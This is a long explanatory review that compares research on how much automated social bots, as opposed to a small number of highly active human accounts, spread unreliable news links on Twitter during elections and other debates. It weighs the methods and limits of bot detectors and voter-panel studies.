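The 73.7% excludes most of the people who posted links, so it can't be compared directly with the 31% that Shao and colleagues estimated for 2016. A rough correction using the paper's tables gives a total of 76,000 to 91,000 unreliable links, depending on whether the published totals include accounts that the team later removed for not belonging to a political community. Bots posted 15,200 of those links, or 17% to 20%. The same calculation gives 11% to 14% for reliable links.

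Bots favoured unreliable news in this sample. Likely bots posted 105 unreliable links for every 100 reliable ones, compared with 64 for likely humans. But accounts outside the top tenth posted at least four fifths of the unreliable links.

Partisanship could explain some of the difference. *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations* (2020) reports that right-leaning accounts were more likely to share low-credibility sources, and the largest community in Pratelli and colleagues' data consisted mainly of Republican supporters. If BotometerLite flagged more accounts on the right, the flagged accounts would share more unreliable links even if they behaved just like people with the same politics. Comparing bots and people within each political camp would help show how much of the difference is due to partisanship.

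A narrower study of the same election, *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022), looked at video links in discussions of alleged voter fraud. It estimates that bots were only 2.8% of the accounts that shared links to YouTube or its smaller rival BitChute, though their share of the posts may have been different.

### The pandemic and other debates

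In *Prevalence of Low-Credibility Information on Twitter During the COVID-19 Outbreak*, Yang, Torres-Lugo and Menczer (2020) made a similar comparison outside elections. From a random 10% of public tweets, they selected those posted between 9 and 29 March 2020 that contained a link and either #coronavirus or #covid19. They matched the links to a list of 570 low-credibility sources and classified accounts as bots using a BotometerLite threshold of 0.5.

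| Links to | Bots' share of the accounts that posted them |
|---|---|
| Low-credibility sources | 12.1% |
| *New York Times* | 6.5% |
| US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 10.6% |
| All sites in the sample | 11.7% |

These percentages count each account once, however many links it posted. By this measure, bots were hardly more common among accounts that shared unreliable links than among accounts that shared any link, but almost twice as common as among accounts that shared links to the *New York Times*. The size of the difference therefore depends heavily on the comparison group.

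The gap widened when Yang and colleagues counted posts, because some of the bots that shared low-credibility links did so very often. Bots produced a significantly larger share of posts with low-credibility links than of all posts with links, although accounts that were likely human still produced the majority. Low-credibility links appeared in 0.89% of the posts, slightly less than the 0.98% that linked to the *New York Times* alone.

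Other studies found differences in the same direction. According to *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2022), the median daily bot score was 0.25 for posts with low-credibility links and 0.22 for all posts about vaccines. The gap is small, and these scores can't be used to calculate the share of posts made by bots. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* reports that a small number of bots produced a disproportionate amount of content and generally shared lower-quality news than people did.

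*The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019) classed as bots 9,396 (7.4%) of 127,275 accounts in an Italian debate about migration. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) describes research on Italy's immigration debate in which bots posted more content from unreliable sources than people did. Much of this content stayed within a few clusters of accounts, so many users in the wider debate may never have seen it.

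### Junk news in France, Britain and Germany

In 2017 the Oxford group that had studied Michigan repeated its work in three European countries. It again collected posts with election hashtags, applied its rule of 50 posts a day and had coders sort the links by source. *Junk News and Bots during the German Parliamentary Election* (Neudert, Kollanyi and Howard, 2017) compiles the results. Its figures for junk news exclude spam, other non-political links and pages that no longer opened.

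| Sample, all from 2017 | Posts by highly automated accounts | Links to junk news |
|---|---|---|
| France, March | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| France, late April | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| UK, early May | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| UK, late May and early June | 16.5% | 11.4% |
| Germany, February | 5.7% | 12.5% |
| Germany, September | 7.4% | 11.5% |

If bots supplied most of the junk news, we might expect more of it where automation was higher. Across these six samples, the correlation between the two is about −0.03, effectively zero. Six samples from three countries are too few to settle the question. The group also did not report which accounts posted the junk, so highly automated accounts could have posted nearly all of it or almost none.

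The rise in France needs particular caution. *Junk News and Bots during the French Presidential Election* (Desigaud, Howard and colleagues, 2017) reports that the automated share of posts more than doubled between the two rounds of voting. But the researchers had also changed the hashtags they tracked, and the number of posts they collected each day rose from 120,000 to 320,000. An account that posts 60 times a day about an election counts as automated only if at least 50 of those posts use a hashtag on the researchers' list. A new list can therefore cause a person's account to be counted as automated even if the person posts exactly as before.

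Some of the highly automated accounts may well have been run by hand. Gallacher, Kaminska and colleagues (2017) found in *Junk News and Bots during the 2017 UK General Election* that these accounts' activity in Britain rose and fell with other users' during waking hours, as it had in France. Either enthusiastic supporters or software that retweets new posts would produce this pattern.

Press reports could make junk news sound much more common than researchers had found. Fortune's *Fake News Floods France Ahead of Sunday’s Presidential Election* (2017) reported that misinformation had at times made up a quarter of the political links shared on Twitter in France. Desigaud and colleagues put junk news at 4% of all links before the first round and 6% between the rounds. Fortune's figure probably refers to their category of "other" political content, which excluded professional news and material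 from parties, governments and experts.

### The Macron leaks

Two days before the second round of the French election, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a large collection of emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Official investigations concluded that the leaked documents were not fabricated but contained no evidence for the accompanying accusations of tax fraud. Ferrara (2017), in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, studied how the story spread on Twitter.

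Ferrara collected almost 17 million election posts from 27 April to 7 May. About 350,000 of them (2%) used hashtags connected with the leaks or with attacks on Macron. These came from 99,378 accounts, and he classed 18,324 of the accounts (18%) as bots. The bots averaged 2.86 of these posts each and the humans 3.81, so bots produced about 15% of the posts.

This is the reverse of the 2016 US pattern, in which 6% of accounts posted 31% of the unreliable links. Ferrara suggests that the bots posted less to avoid detection. Another possibility is that many of the accounts classed as bots were new or little-used accounts belonging to people. The detector used ten pieces of profile data, including whether the profile still had its default settings and how many tweets the account had marked as favourites. The accounts it classed as bots had an average of 228 favourites, against 13,774 for those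 it classed as human.

Ferrara checked the 15 most active bots and found that 13 had been deleted, suspended or restricted. He treats this as an accuracy of 87%, but Twitter also suspends accounts run by people, and a result for the 15 busiest accounts may not hold for the thousands that posted once or twice. A few groups of accounts with similar names and behaviour are better evidence of organisation. Some accounts had also supported Trump in November 2016, stopped posting, and started again for the leaks.

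The most shared link about the leaks led to an article in *The Gateway Pundit*, a site that Bovet and Makse had classed as fake news. In the wider discussion of the election, the most shared links included articles in *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro* and *The Guardian*. Ferrara did not report what share of either kind of link came from bots. He found that most people involved in the leaks campaign wrote in English and that "MAGA" and "Trump" were the most common terms in their profiles, so few seem to have been French voters.

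### The dispute over Catalonia

Catalonia held an independence referendum on 1 October 2017 in defiance of the Spanish government, and police used force against voters. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018), in *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, analysed 3.6 million posts by 523,000 users from the days around the vote. They classed almost a third of the users as bots and found that these accounts wrote 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies.

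To identify the political camps, they linked two accounts only if one had retweeted the other and had also replied to or mentioned it. This left two groups of about 6,300 accounts each, one of which supported independence. They measured how central each account was with PageRank, which scores an account higher if other central accounts interact with it. Humans were 1.8 times as central as bots, but the bots directed most of their activity at the best-connected humans. Among supporters of independence, only bots used hashtags in ways that linked the vote with fighting, shame and police violence.

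Stella and colleagues conclude that bots worked from the edge of the network to expose influential people to inflammatory content. However, in the full data, 74% of the interactions from bots to humans were retweets. If a bot retweets a well-known politician, the post goes to the bot's followers, and the politician may never notice. Most Twitter users also retweet popular people.

Some of the negative content may simply reflect the day's news. The team read 2,413 tweets and found that the bots mainly promoted news headlines from popular accounts, which would be negative on a day of police violence even if they were accurate. This doesn't explain the hashtags that only bots used, but that result depends on having classified the accounts correctly.

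De Domenico reached a more sceptical conclusion in a later paper, *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021). The study covered about 630,000 users who posted about the referendum and 880,000 who posted about France's Yellow Vest protests in late 2018. The researchers classed about four in ten accounts in each debate as unverified bots. Fewer than 1% belonged to a group they called "media", but these accounts received far more retweets each than the bots did, even after the researchers allowed for follower numbers and how often an account retweeted others.

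The "media" accounts were Twitter-verified accounts that behaved like bots, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures. A newspaper's automatic headline feed would count as "media", although other researchers would count it as a bot. The result therefore partly means that well-known automated accounts were retweeted more than obscure ones.

This result also describes the average account. There were so few media accounts that they produced only a small share of all messages and received a small share of retweets. The unverified bots posted more in total and interacted with more people. Messages from bots also received somewhat more retweets than messages from ordinary human accounts.

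González-Bailón and De Domenico also checked whether bots had made some news outlets more visible on Twitter than they were on the web. The outlets that gained most were retweeted by more bots, but also by more people. Bots' share of the retweeting accounts was unrelated to how much an outlet gained.

Both papers place bots outside the centre of the debate, so they contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Stella and colleagues emphasise whom the bots contacted and what they sent, while González-Bailón and De Domenico emphasise who received attention. Neither paper rated the reliability of links, and an inflammatory post can be accurate. Nor did either paper measure opinions, so *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) goes too far in citing the Catalan vote as a case of bots harming democratic discourse.

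### Sudden increases before a vote

*Brexit and bots* (Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco, 2022) studied the British general election of December 2019 using more than 10 million English-language posts containing the word "Brexit". The researchers counted unverified accounts as bots if Botometer gave them a complete automation probability (CAP) of at least 0.43, a threshold they chose so that the top 7% of users would qualify. Bots made up about 2% of daily users in late November and 11% on election day, and their share then fell quickly.

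The team describes the increase, which began after a televised debate on 6 December, as an injection of new bots. These accounts posted less than the earlier bots, and often retweeted only once or a few times. On election day the number of users also rose to about 350,000, from as few as 50,000 on quieter days. Many people who seldom use Twitter probably posted about the vote, and Botometer is known to give inactive accounts high bot scores. The increase could therefore reflect new bots, occasional users, or both.

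The likely bots attracted little attention, and their posts accounted for fewer than 1% of the retweets by ordinary users. Bruno and colleagues listed the websites that bots and suspended accounts promoted most, including Breitbart, but did not rate the sites or calculate the bots' share of unreliable links. Botometer couldn't score suspended accounts, which made up 23% of a community of Trump supporters in the data. It labelled only 3.7% of that community as bots, but some of the suspended accounts may have been bots too.

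Bots also seem to have been most active in the last week before Spain's November 2019 general election, according to an earlier study summarised in *BOTTER* (2021). That study monitored Twitter for 38 days and measured bots but not the reliability of links. The team found it hard to estimate the accounts' effect.

### Brazil from 2018 to 2022

Bal and Pacheco (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, studied 315 million Twitter posts about Brazilian politics from 30 August 2018 to 30 June 2022, a period that includes the election of Jair Bolsonaro but ends before the 2022 vote. They matched the posts to existing BotometerLite scores and repeated most of the analysis at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

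The bots' apparent behavior depended on the threshold used to classify them. At 0.5 and 0.7, only 5% to 10% of their posts were original, and most of the rest were retweets and replies. At 0.9, replies rose from about 25% of the bots' posts to nearly 80% after the 2018 election. Among humans, replies stayed between 20% and 40%. Bal and Pacheco suggest that operators used replies to enter and disrupt conversations, but they did not identify any operators, and customer-service bots also post mostly replies.

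They measured emotional tone by matching words to a Portuguese dictionary of positive and negative terms. The bots' average tone changed less from day to day than the humans' did at the two lower thresholds, but more at 0.9. This could be because the most bot-like accounts were more provocative, or because there were fewer of them, since averages of small groups vary more.

Bal and Pacheco also sorted the posts from October 2018 into topics, using a statistical method that groups words often found together. They trained separate models for bots and humans, each with 20 topics. Bolsonaro came up repeatedly in the bots' topics, though one was about the campaign of his opponent, Fernando Haddad. The humans' topics covered more candidates, voting arrangements and social problems. The researchers named the topics themselves, with help from ChatGPT, so the comparison involves some judgement.

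The researchers removed all web addresses before analysing the text, so their study describes how accounts that were likely bots took part in Brazilian politics but not whether those accounts shared unreliable news.

### The studies side by side

The table compares the main election studies with the 2016 estimate. A dash means the study did not report the figure and it can't be calculated from the published results.

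| Election and study | Sample | How links were rated | How bots were labelled | Bots' share of accounts | Of all posts | Of unreliable links | Of reliable links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016, Shao and colleagues | 915 accounts that shared low-credibility articles | Site lists | Botometer above 0.5 | 6% | – | 31% | – |
| US 2020, Pratelli and colleagues | 3.3 million posts naming a candidate and a state | NewsGuard | BotometerLite, top tenth | 10%, by definition | At least 12% | 17–20% | 11–14% |
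| France 2017, Desigaud and colleagues | 960,000 posts with election hashtags | By hand | 50 posts a day | – | 16% | – | – |
| France 2017, Ferrara | 350,000 posts about the Macron leaks | Not rated | Model using ten profile features | 18% | 15% | – | – |
| UK 2017, Gallacher and colleagues | 1.4 million posts with election hashtags | By hand | 50 posts a day | – | 12% | – | – |
| Germany 2017, Neudert and colleagues | 985,000 posts with election hashtags | Mostly by site list | 50 posts a day | 0.06% | 7% | – | – |
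| Catalonia 2017, Stella and colleagues | 3.6 million posts about the referendum | Not rated | Model using ten profile features | Almost 33% | 24% | – | – |
| Catalonia 2017, González-Bailón and De Domenico | 630,000 users | Not rated | Their own classifier | About 40% | – | – | – |
| UK 2019, Bruno and colleagues | 10 million posts about Brexit | Not rated | Botometer, CAP of at least 0.43 | 7%, by definition | – | – | – |

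Only the two American rows give a share of unreliable links, and the 2020 figures were calculated from the paper's tables. The European figures can't show whether bots there posted a third of the unreliable links, the share estimated for 2016. All these studies cover Twitter before it became X.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation in bot estimates comes from differences between detectors. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) classifies just over 12% of the accounts in its Yellow Vest network as bots, while González-Bailón and De Domenico found about 40% in their data on the same protests. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain a threefold gap.

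The methods also pick out different kinds of account. The rule of 50 posts a day finds only the busiest accounts. In Germany, 92 of 149,573 users met it, and they posted about 80 times a day each. The models based on ten profile features flagged many quiet accounts, so in Catalonia the average "bot" posted about three fifths as much as the average human. During the same German campaign, Keller and Klinger counted about 83,000 bots among the parties' followers, most of whom may never have posted about the election.

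Bruno and colleagues, and Pratelli and colleagues, decided in advance how many accounts to label as bots, so the 7% and 10% in the table would have been the same in a debate without any bots. Their results are more useful for comparing one day, community or type of link with another than for estimating how common bots were.

Language can add bot-detection errors that differ between countries. *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter*, on Iran's 2021 presidential election, reports average CAPs of 0.81 and 0.78 for the most retweeted 1% of accounts in the two main communities. If those figures were right, about four in five of these accounts would be bots. But Botometer's problems with languages other than English may have inflated the scores. BotometerLite avoids these problems, though its training accounts may still differ from accounts in Brazil or Iran.

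The choice of topic affects both the accounts and the links in a sample. The posts Ferrara studied about the Macron leaks made up 2% of the French election debate and came largely from the American right. A study of the rest of the debate would have described different people sharing different sites. The way researchers sample accounts also affects the results. In *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, more than 70% of the accounts chosen through a sample of posts had shared a low-credibility link at least once, perhaps only because they posted so much.

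Countries also differ in how much unreliable news there is to share. Junk news made up 34% of the relevant links in the Michigan sample but between 5% and 13% in the European ones. Where there is less of it, a few accounts can considerably change the proportion posted by bots. Neudert and colleagues classified 11,646 links, about a tenth of all those they had collected, and found that 1,055 were junk. If the rest were similar, the German debate contained about 10,500 junk links in ten days. One bot posting 100 a day would have accounted for almost 10% of the total.

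## The few accounts behind most of the links

To test whether the accounts posting the most unreliable links are bots, researchers can start with people who are known to exist, find their Twitter accounts and count what they post.

In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues found that 0.1% of users had shared about 80% of the fake news. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their own study, *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (2024). Grinberg's team called these users supersharers and suggested that they were cyborgs, people who let software post for them. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg tested that suggestion with data from the 2020 election.

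### Matching voters to accounts

Both teams used a voter panel, a set of Twitter accounts that researchers have linked to US voter records. *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) describes how the accounts were linked. The researchers began with 290 million Twitter profiles active between January 2014 and March 2017, and voter records from a company called TargetSmart. They linked a profile to a voter if the full name and location matched and nobody else in that city had the same name in either dataset. If the profile gave only a state, the name had to be unique in that state. This method would exclude a John Smith in Chicago, because the records contain several, but would probably keep somebody with a rare surname in a small town.

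This produced a panel of 1.5 million accounts, about 3% of adult Twitter users in the United States. Of these, 664,391 posted or liked something between July and November 2020. The voter records also gave each person's age, gender, race and party registration, which researchers otherwise have to guess from a profile.

Another team compared the panel with a random survey of registered voters by the Pew Research Center. The panel had slightly too many white people and women and slightly too few Hispanic and Asian people, so it represents registered voters on Twitter fairly well. The comparison doesn't show whether the panel also represents Twitter accounts.

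### The 2,107 supersharers

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues studied political posts with links from August to November 2020, including retweets and replies. They used a statistical model to identify political posts, and human readers agreed with 88.8% of its selections.

The team called a site a fake news source if it failed at least three of NewsGuard's nine criteria and resembled the sites on Grinberg's earlier list. This definition is somewhat stricter than the usual NewsGuard cutoff of 60. It excludes Breitbart, for example, but includes the Daily Caller. The team also read 50 articles from these sites that panel members had shared, and found that fact-checkers had rejected the main claim in 17, compared with one of 50 articles from other sites. The listed sites therefore carried many more false stories, but most of the links to them did not lead to a documented falsehood.

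On an average day, 7.0% of the panel's political news links led to these sites. Only 2,107 people, or 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of all the panel's links to them. The team chose the 80% cutoff in advance, then counted down from the most frequent posters until it reached that share.

Supersharers' 0.3% share of the panel seems much less extraordinary when the comparison is limited to people who posted at least three unreliable links. About 98% of the panel posted fewer than three in the whole period. Supersharers were 17% of the remaining group, which also included 10,464 other people.

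Political news of any kind comes from a minority of users. In the same panel, 11,199 people (1.7%) posted 80% of the political links to other news sites. But unreliable links were even more concentrated, and more so than 99% of the topics extracted from a sample of 12 million of the panel's posts. This remained true when compared with topics that had a similar number of posts or users, so the small size of the subject doesn't explain the concentration.

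The same people also kept posting unreliable links month after month. Using only the August data, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found 1,639 supersharers, 1,421 of whom were also in the final group. These 1,639 people posted about 67% of the panel's unreliable links from September to November. A group chosen by luck would have contributed far less in those later months, although any list of one month's most active accounts will partly reflect luck, such as one story that somebody posted fifty times.

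The supersharers' average age was 58, compared with 41 for the panel, and 59% were women, so as a group they don't fit the common image of an online manipulator as a young man with technical skills. Women were over-represented only among the Republican supersharers, and the difference disappeared when the team widened the group to include people who posted somewhat less. Florida, Arizona and Texas each had a larger share of the supersharers than of the panel.

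Most supersharers with a recorded party leaned right, and Republicans were heavily over-represented, though the published figures differ. The share of registered Republicans is 64% in the article but 38% in a table in the supplement, compared with 14% for the panel. The lower figure may include people with no party on record, since some states, including Texas, don't register voters by party.

### Who could see their posts

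The supersharers had an audience. Among the 641,144 panel members whose networks the team could retrieve, 5.2% followed at least one supersharer. The median supersharer had 1,148 followers, about seven times the panel's median of 163. About half of the supersharers with followers in the panel got at least one reply, retweet or quote from another panel member, compared with 8.6% in a random group of panel members.

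Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated what people might have seen by examining the political news posted by the accounts each person followed, using the Decahose, Twitter's 10% sample of public posts. For the average panel member, 1.66% of that news linked to fake news sources. For the average follower of a supersharer, the share was 4.11%, and supersharers had posted about a quarter of those links. Supersharers were the only source of such links for 11.3% of their followers.

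These figures describe what was available, not what anyone read. They leave out posts that Twitter's algorithm inserted from accounts a person didn't follow, and they don't account for the order in which posts appeared. They also don't show that following a supersharer made anyone's feed worse, because someone who follows one probably chooses to follow other accounts that share the same sites.

### Were they using software?

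Baribi-Bartov and colleagues looked for automation in three ways. They compared supersharers with a random group of 11,199 panel members and with the 11,199 heaviest sharers of other political news. The posting figures in the table are averages, and the rest are percentages of accounts, except in the row on retweets.

| | Random panel members | Heaviest sharers of other political news | Supersharers |
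|---|---|---|---|
| Political news links a day | 0.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Links to fake news sources a day | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| Judged automated, among accounts with high bot scores | 1.2% | 4.0% | 7.1% |
| Used an app that can post automatically | 4.1% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Retweets as a share of the average person's posts | 32.7% | 59.9% | 74.7% |
| Suspended by December 2021 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 23% |

The researchers used version 4 of Botometer to score accounts. From each group, they drew a random sample of up to 100 accounts with a bot score of at least 0.7 and judged by hand whether the posts looked automated. They looked for bursts of posts, a lack of genuine personal content, an extremely narrow subject and incoherent text. If the scores were probabilities, at least 70% of the sampled accounts should have been bots. Among supersharers, the team judged 7.1%, or about seven accounts, to be potentially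 automated, with a 95% interval of 2.0% to 12.2%.

The 7.1% is a share of the supersharers with the highest Botometer scores, not of all 2,107. The team uses it as an upper limit for the whole group, reasoning that bots should be rarer among accounts with lower scores. That should hold even if Botometer is a mediocre detector. The limit is less reliable if the people judging the accounts missed some bots, as people often do.

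Even if at most 7.1% of supersharers were bots, bots could have posted a larger share of the group's unreliable links. If 7.1% were bots and each posted three times as many unreliable links as a human supersharer, bots would have posted about 19% of the group's links, and people would still have posted the other 81%.

The hand check tested for fully automated accounts, so it provides little evidence about cyborgs. Someone who writes a few posts a day and lets a program retweet a hundred more would still have plenty of genuine personal content. The other two tests are more directly relevant to Grinberg's suggestion.

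The team next compared the hours at which accounts posted, the gaps between posts, and the length and number of sessions, counting posts within 45 minutes of each other as one session. Supersharers posted at much the same hours as everyone else. Their gaps were slightly shorter and their sessions slightly longer, as we would expect of people who post more. This comparison would have revealed a scheduler that posts through the night, but it might have missed software that retweets new posts.

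Finally, the team checked which apps had sent the posts and labelled those that could schedule posts or send them automatically, such as TweetDeck and MeetEdgar. Only about 3.5% of supersharers used one. The supplement gives two different figures for the random panel members, 4.1% and 6.8%, but both are higher than the figure for supersharers. This is fairly good evidence that most supersharers did not rely on ordinary scheduling tools, but it is not evidence against bots that work through Twitter's own website.

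Supersharers stood out for how much they retweeted. On average, 74.7% of a supersharer's posts were retweets and only about 6% were original, compared with 27% original posts for the random panel members. A retweet takes a couple of taps, so Baribi-Bartov and colleagues conclude that "manual and persistent retweeting" is the simplest explanation for the volume, though they can't rule out more sophisticated automation. But retweeting is also about the easiest thing to automate, so the high share of retweets shows only that a person could have managed the volume. The evidence for human activity comes mainly from the apps the accounts used and the timing of their posts.

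The average supersharer posted only 15.9 political links a day, including 2.8 to fake news sources. But 35% of supersharers retweeted more than 200 times on at least one day. Two hundred retweets in a 16-hour day is about one every five minutes, which is a lot but well within what a determined person can do.

### Two rules that would have called them bots

The supersharers are a useful check on other researchers' methods because nearly every account belongs to a voter. On average, they retweeted more than 50 times on 36 of the 122 days. The Oxford group's rule of 50 posts a day counted only posts with election hashtags, so it would not have flagged every supersharer, but it could easily have flagged many in a nine-day sample around a vote.

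High suspension rates can have little to do with automation, although Ferrara and the Pew Research Center treated suspensions as support for their bot labels. Twitter had suspended 23% of the supersharers by December 2021, more than 200 times the rate for the random panel members. About 85% of these suspensions came in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol.

Shao and colleagues' detector labelled a third of their 1,000 most active sharers as bots. The hand check of the supersharers suggests that a high bot score is weak evidence that a very active partisan account is automated. But Shao and colleagues took their accounts from all of Twitter, so the two groups differ in more than how they were checked.

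### What a panel of voters leaves out

Matching a panel to voter records by real name leaves out most bots. A bot called "PatriotEagle1776" won't match any voter, and one with an invented name will match only if exactly one voter in the place given on its profile has that name. The panel also starts from profiles that were active by March 2017, so it misses accounts opened for the 2020 campaign. A few bots could still get in, for example by copying a real person's name and city, and the hand check may have found some of those.

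We can't tell from the study what share of all unreliable links came from people. Whether bots outside the panel posted no unreliable links in 2020 or ten times as many as all the people on Twitter combined, the same 2,107 supersharers would have posted the same 80% of the panel's unreliable links.

The panel also leaves out many people. The deceptive "Annabelle Trump" account, which Bovet and Makse thought was run by a real person, would not match any voter under that name. Neither would the many users who write about politics under a pseudonym because they don't want their employer to know. If such people post more unreliable links than those who use their own names, the panel understates how much people contribute.

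The data on feeds cover every account that a panel member followed, so they give a rough idea of how many unreliable links came from outside the panel. Followers of supersharers were 5.2% of the panel, and unreliable links were about 2.5 times as common in their feeds as in the average feed. If everyone's feed contained the same amount of political news, these followers' feeds held about 13% of the unreliable links in all the panel's feeds. Supersharers posted a quarter of those, or about 3% of the total. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since people who follow supersharers are likely to follow more political accounts.

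The other 97% or so came from accounts outside the 2,107. The panel contains only about 3% of adult American users, so most human supersharers must be outside it too, and we can't conclude that bots posted the remainder. The calculation shows only that the voter panel directly covers a small part of the supply.

The panel is a much better test for cyborgs. A voter who connects her account to an automatic posting service still has a name and a city, so the matching doesn't exclude her. The low use of such apps is therefore evidence against Grinberg's suggestion for 2020, though the 2016 supersharers may have behaved differently.

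The panel shows that people can post this many unreliable links without software. Its registered voters showed little sign of automation, yet a fraction of a percent of them posted most of the unreliable links. Before the panel, researchers could reasonably suspect bots when they saw such concentration, but concentration alone no longer points to bots.

### The accounts that others retweet

If three quarters of a supersharer's posts are retweets, other accounts wrote the originals. DeVerna and colleagues looked for what they call superspreaders, accounts whose own posts of unreliable links spread widely. A superspreader need not post often. A television host whose single post of an unreliable link gets 5,000 retweets may contribute more to the spread than a supersharer who retweets all day.

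The dataset contains every post in the Decahose from January to October 2020 that linked to one of 738 sites on the Iffy+ list of low-credibility sources. It has 2,397,388 posts by 448,103 accounts, which were not filtered for voters and so include bots, pseudonymous users and people outside the United States. The period covers most of the presidential campaign and the first months of the pandemic, so many of the links had nothing to do with the election.

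DeVerna and colleagues wanted to find out whether a platform could spot superspreaders in advance. They took the 47,012 accounts that had written at least one post with an unreliable link in January or February and ranked them in four ways: by number of followers, number of retweets of their unreliable links, average BotometerLite score, and h-index.

The h-index comes from the study of scientific careers. Here, an account's h-index is the largest number h for which it has written at least h posts with unreliable links that each received at least h retweets. If an account's five such posts received 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 retweets, its h-index is 4, because four of them received at least four. An account with a single such post that received 10,000 retweets has an h-index of 1, because a high score requires many widely retweeted posts.

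They then used the data from March to October to see how much each account was responsible for. The share for account *i* is

M(i) = retweets of unreliable links that *i* originally posted / retweets of all unreliable links

They removed accounts from the top of each ranking and added up these shares. The best possible ranking, which nobody could have known in February, orders accounts by the share itself.

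The top ten accounts by h-index originated 34.6% of the unreliable content retweeted in the following eight months. The top ten by earlier retweets originated 34.3%, and the highest share possible for any ten accounts was 38.1%. The top 1,000 accounts on these two rankings originated 73% to 78%. Ten accounts are about 0.003% of those active in the later period, so the original posting of widely retweeted links was even more concentrated than the sharing of links among voters, although the two percentages have different denominators and count different things.

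Ranking accounts by followers did much worse at the top of the list. The ten most followed accounts were responsible for almost none of the unreliable content, presumably because celebrities and large organisations seldom link to these sites. Ranking by bot score did worst. After DeVerna and colleagues removed more than 2,000 of the most bot-like accounts, most of the unreliable content remained. They infer that bots rarely originate it.

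That inference is sound for content that people share, but not for links in general, because a bot that nobody retweets counts as zero in this calculation, no matter how many links it posts.

The calculation also doesn't account for amplifiers, accounts that spread other people's posts. Suppose a commentator posts a link and gets 1,000 retweets, 400 of them from bots. The calculation assigns all 1,000 to the commentator, so removing the bots would not change the result. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave amplifiers to future research.

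A difference in procedure helps to explain why removing accounts by bot score worked fairly well in Shao and colleagues' 2016 network but badly in DeVerna and colleagues' study. Shao and colleagues deleted both the retweets an account made and those its posts received, while DeVerna and colleagues deleted only the retweets its posts received. Removing a bot that only retweets therefore affects the first test but not the second. The elections, site lists and versions of the detector also differed, so the procedure may not account for the whole gap. Both teams came from the Indiana University group that built Botometer, which deserves credit for publishing a result in which its own bot score did so badly.

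### Who the superspreaders were

DeVerna and colleagues selected the top 1% of accounts by h-index and an equal number of the most retweeted accounts, 250 different accounts in all. By the time they examined them, 111 had been suspended and 17 deleted. Two or more researchers sorted most of the others by type.

Of the 104 active accounts that could be classified, 54 were political, and 91% of those were conservative. The political accounts were mostly anonymous and partisan, but they also included well-known commentators and strategists, Donald Trump Jr., and the official accounts of the Democratic and Republican parties. Another 19 accounts belonged to media outlets or people connected with them, including low-credibility sites promoting their own articles.

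Only 7% of the links that the median superspreader by h-index shared in early 2020 led to low-credibility sources. An account with a very large following can reach a high h-index from a small share of its posts, which is probably how the party accounts got on this list.

It is clear enough that people ran the famous accounts on the list, though a media outlet's account may well post its headlines automatically. The list doesn't prove that the main originators in general were people, because nobody classified the suspended accounts. Only 3% of those were verified, compared with about a third of the rest, so the accounts that the researchers could examine were skewed towards well-known people and organisations, and the researchers would have missed any bots among the suspended ones. The bot score's poor performance suggests that there weren't many, as far as BotometerLite can be trusted.

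Together with the voter panel, this suggests one common way unreliable links spread. A commentator or partisan site posts a link, and a small group of devoted users retweets it many times. Software could do the posting or the retweeting, but there is little sign in these two studies that either required it.

### After the change of ownership

All of this evidence predates Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues note that changes in the user base since then may have changed who the supersharers are. DeVerna and colleagues add that X laid off much of its moderation staff and disbanded its election integrity team, but that users can still reshare posts. The mechanism that produced the concentration therefore still exists, though this doesn't show how strong it is now.

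A later study, on the war in Ukraine rather than an election, found similar concentration. Researchers in Mannheim and Rotterdam analysed about 1.9 million English-language posts and 6.5 million retweets, according to *Zunahme von Desinformation auf Twitter während Umbruchphasen* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw. They found that 0.08% of the accounts were responsible for 30% of the reshared posts with moderate to severe disinformation. These accounts formed tightly connected clusters, largely separate from the rest of the network.

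The press release appeared in November 2026, but the data run from 26 March to 18 May 2023, ending two months before Twitter became X. They cover the platform under its new owner, in the last weeks when researchers could still download posts in bulk. The study also counts posts containing disinformation rather than links to unreliable sites, so comparing its 30% with the 80% among American voters can't show that concentration has fallen. The 0.08% includes accounts of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the activity was automated.

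On 28 October 2022, the day Musk's takeover became official, users created more than 2,400 of the accounts that later spread disinformation, almost 60 times the daily average. Raphaela Andres, one of the researchers, says this could indicate a strategic approach. Ordinary people may also have rushed to join, since the takeover was in the news everywhere and some welcomed it because they expected looser rules. Comparing these accounts with all the others created that day would help to distinguish between the two explanations. Even if there was a deliberate campaign, paid staff could have run the accounts instead of bots.

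The researchers also link the largest wave of disinformation, from 6 to 8 April 2023, to Twitter's decision to lift limits on the visibility of state-controlled media. In *Research With An X Factor* (2025), an earlier University of Mannheim account of what appears to be the same project, the data scientist Heiko Paulheim instead stressed that from March 2023 anyone could buy a blue check mark, and that posts from accounts with one reached more people. He thought Russian actors were probably buying check marks to promote their messages. The two changes came within a few weeks of each other, and Paulheim warned that so much was happening on the platform that it was hard to tie the results to a single cause.

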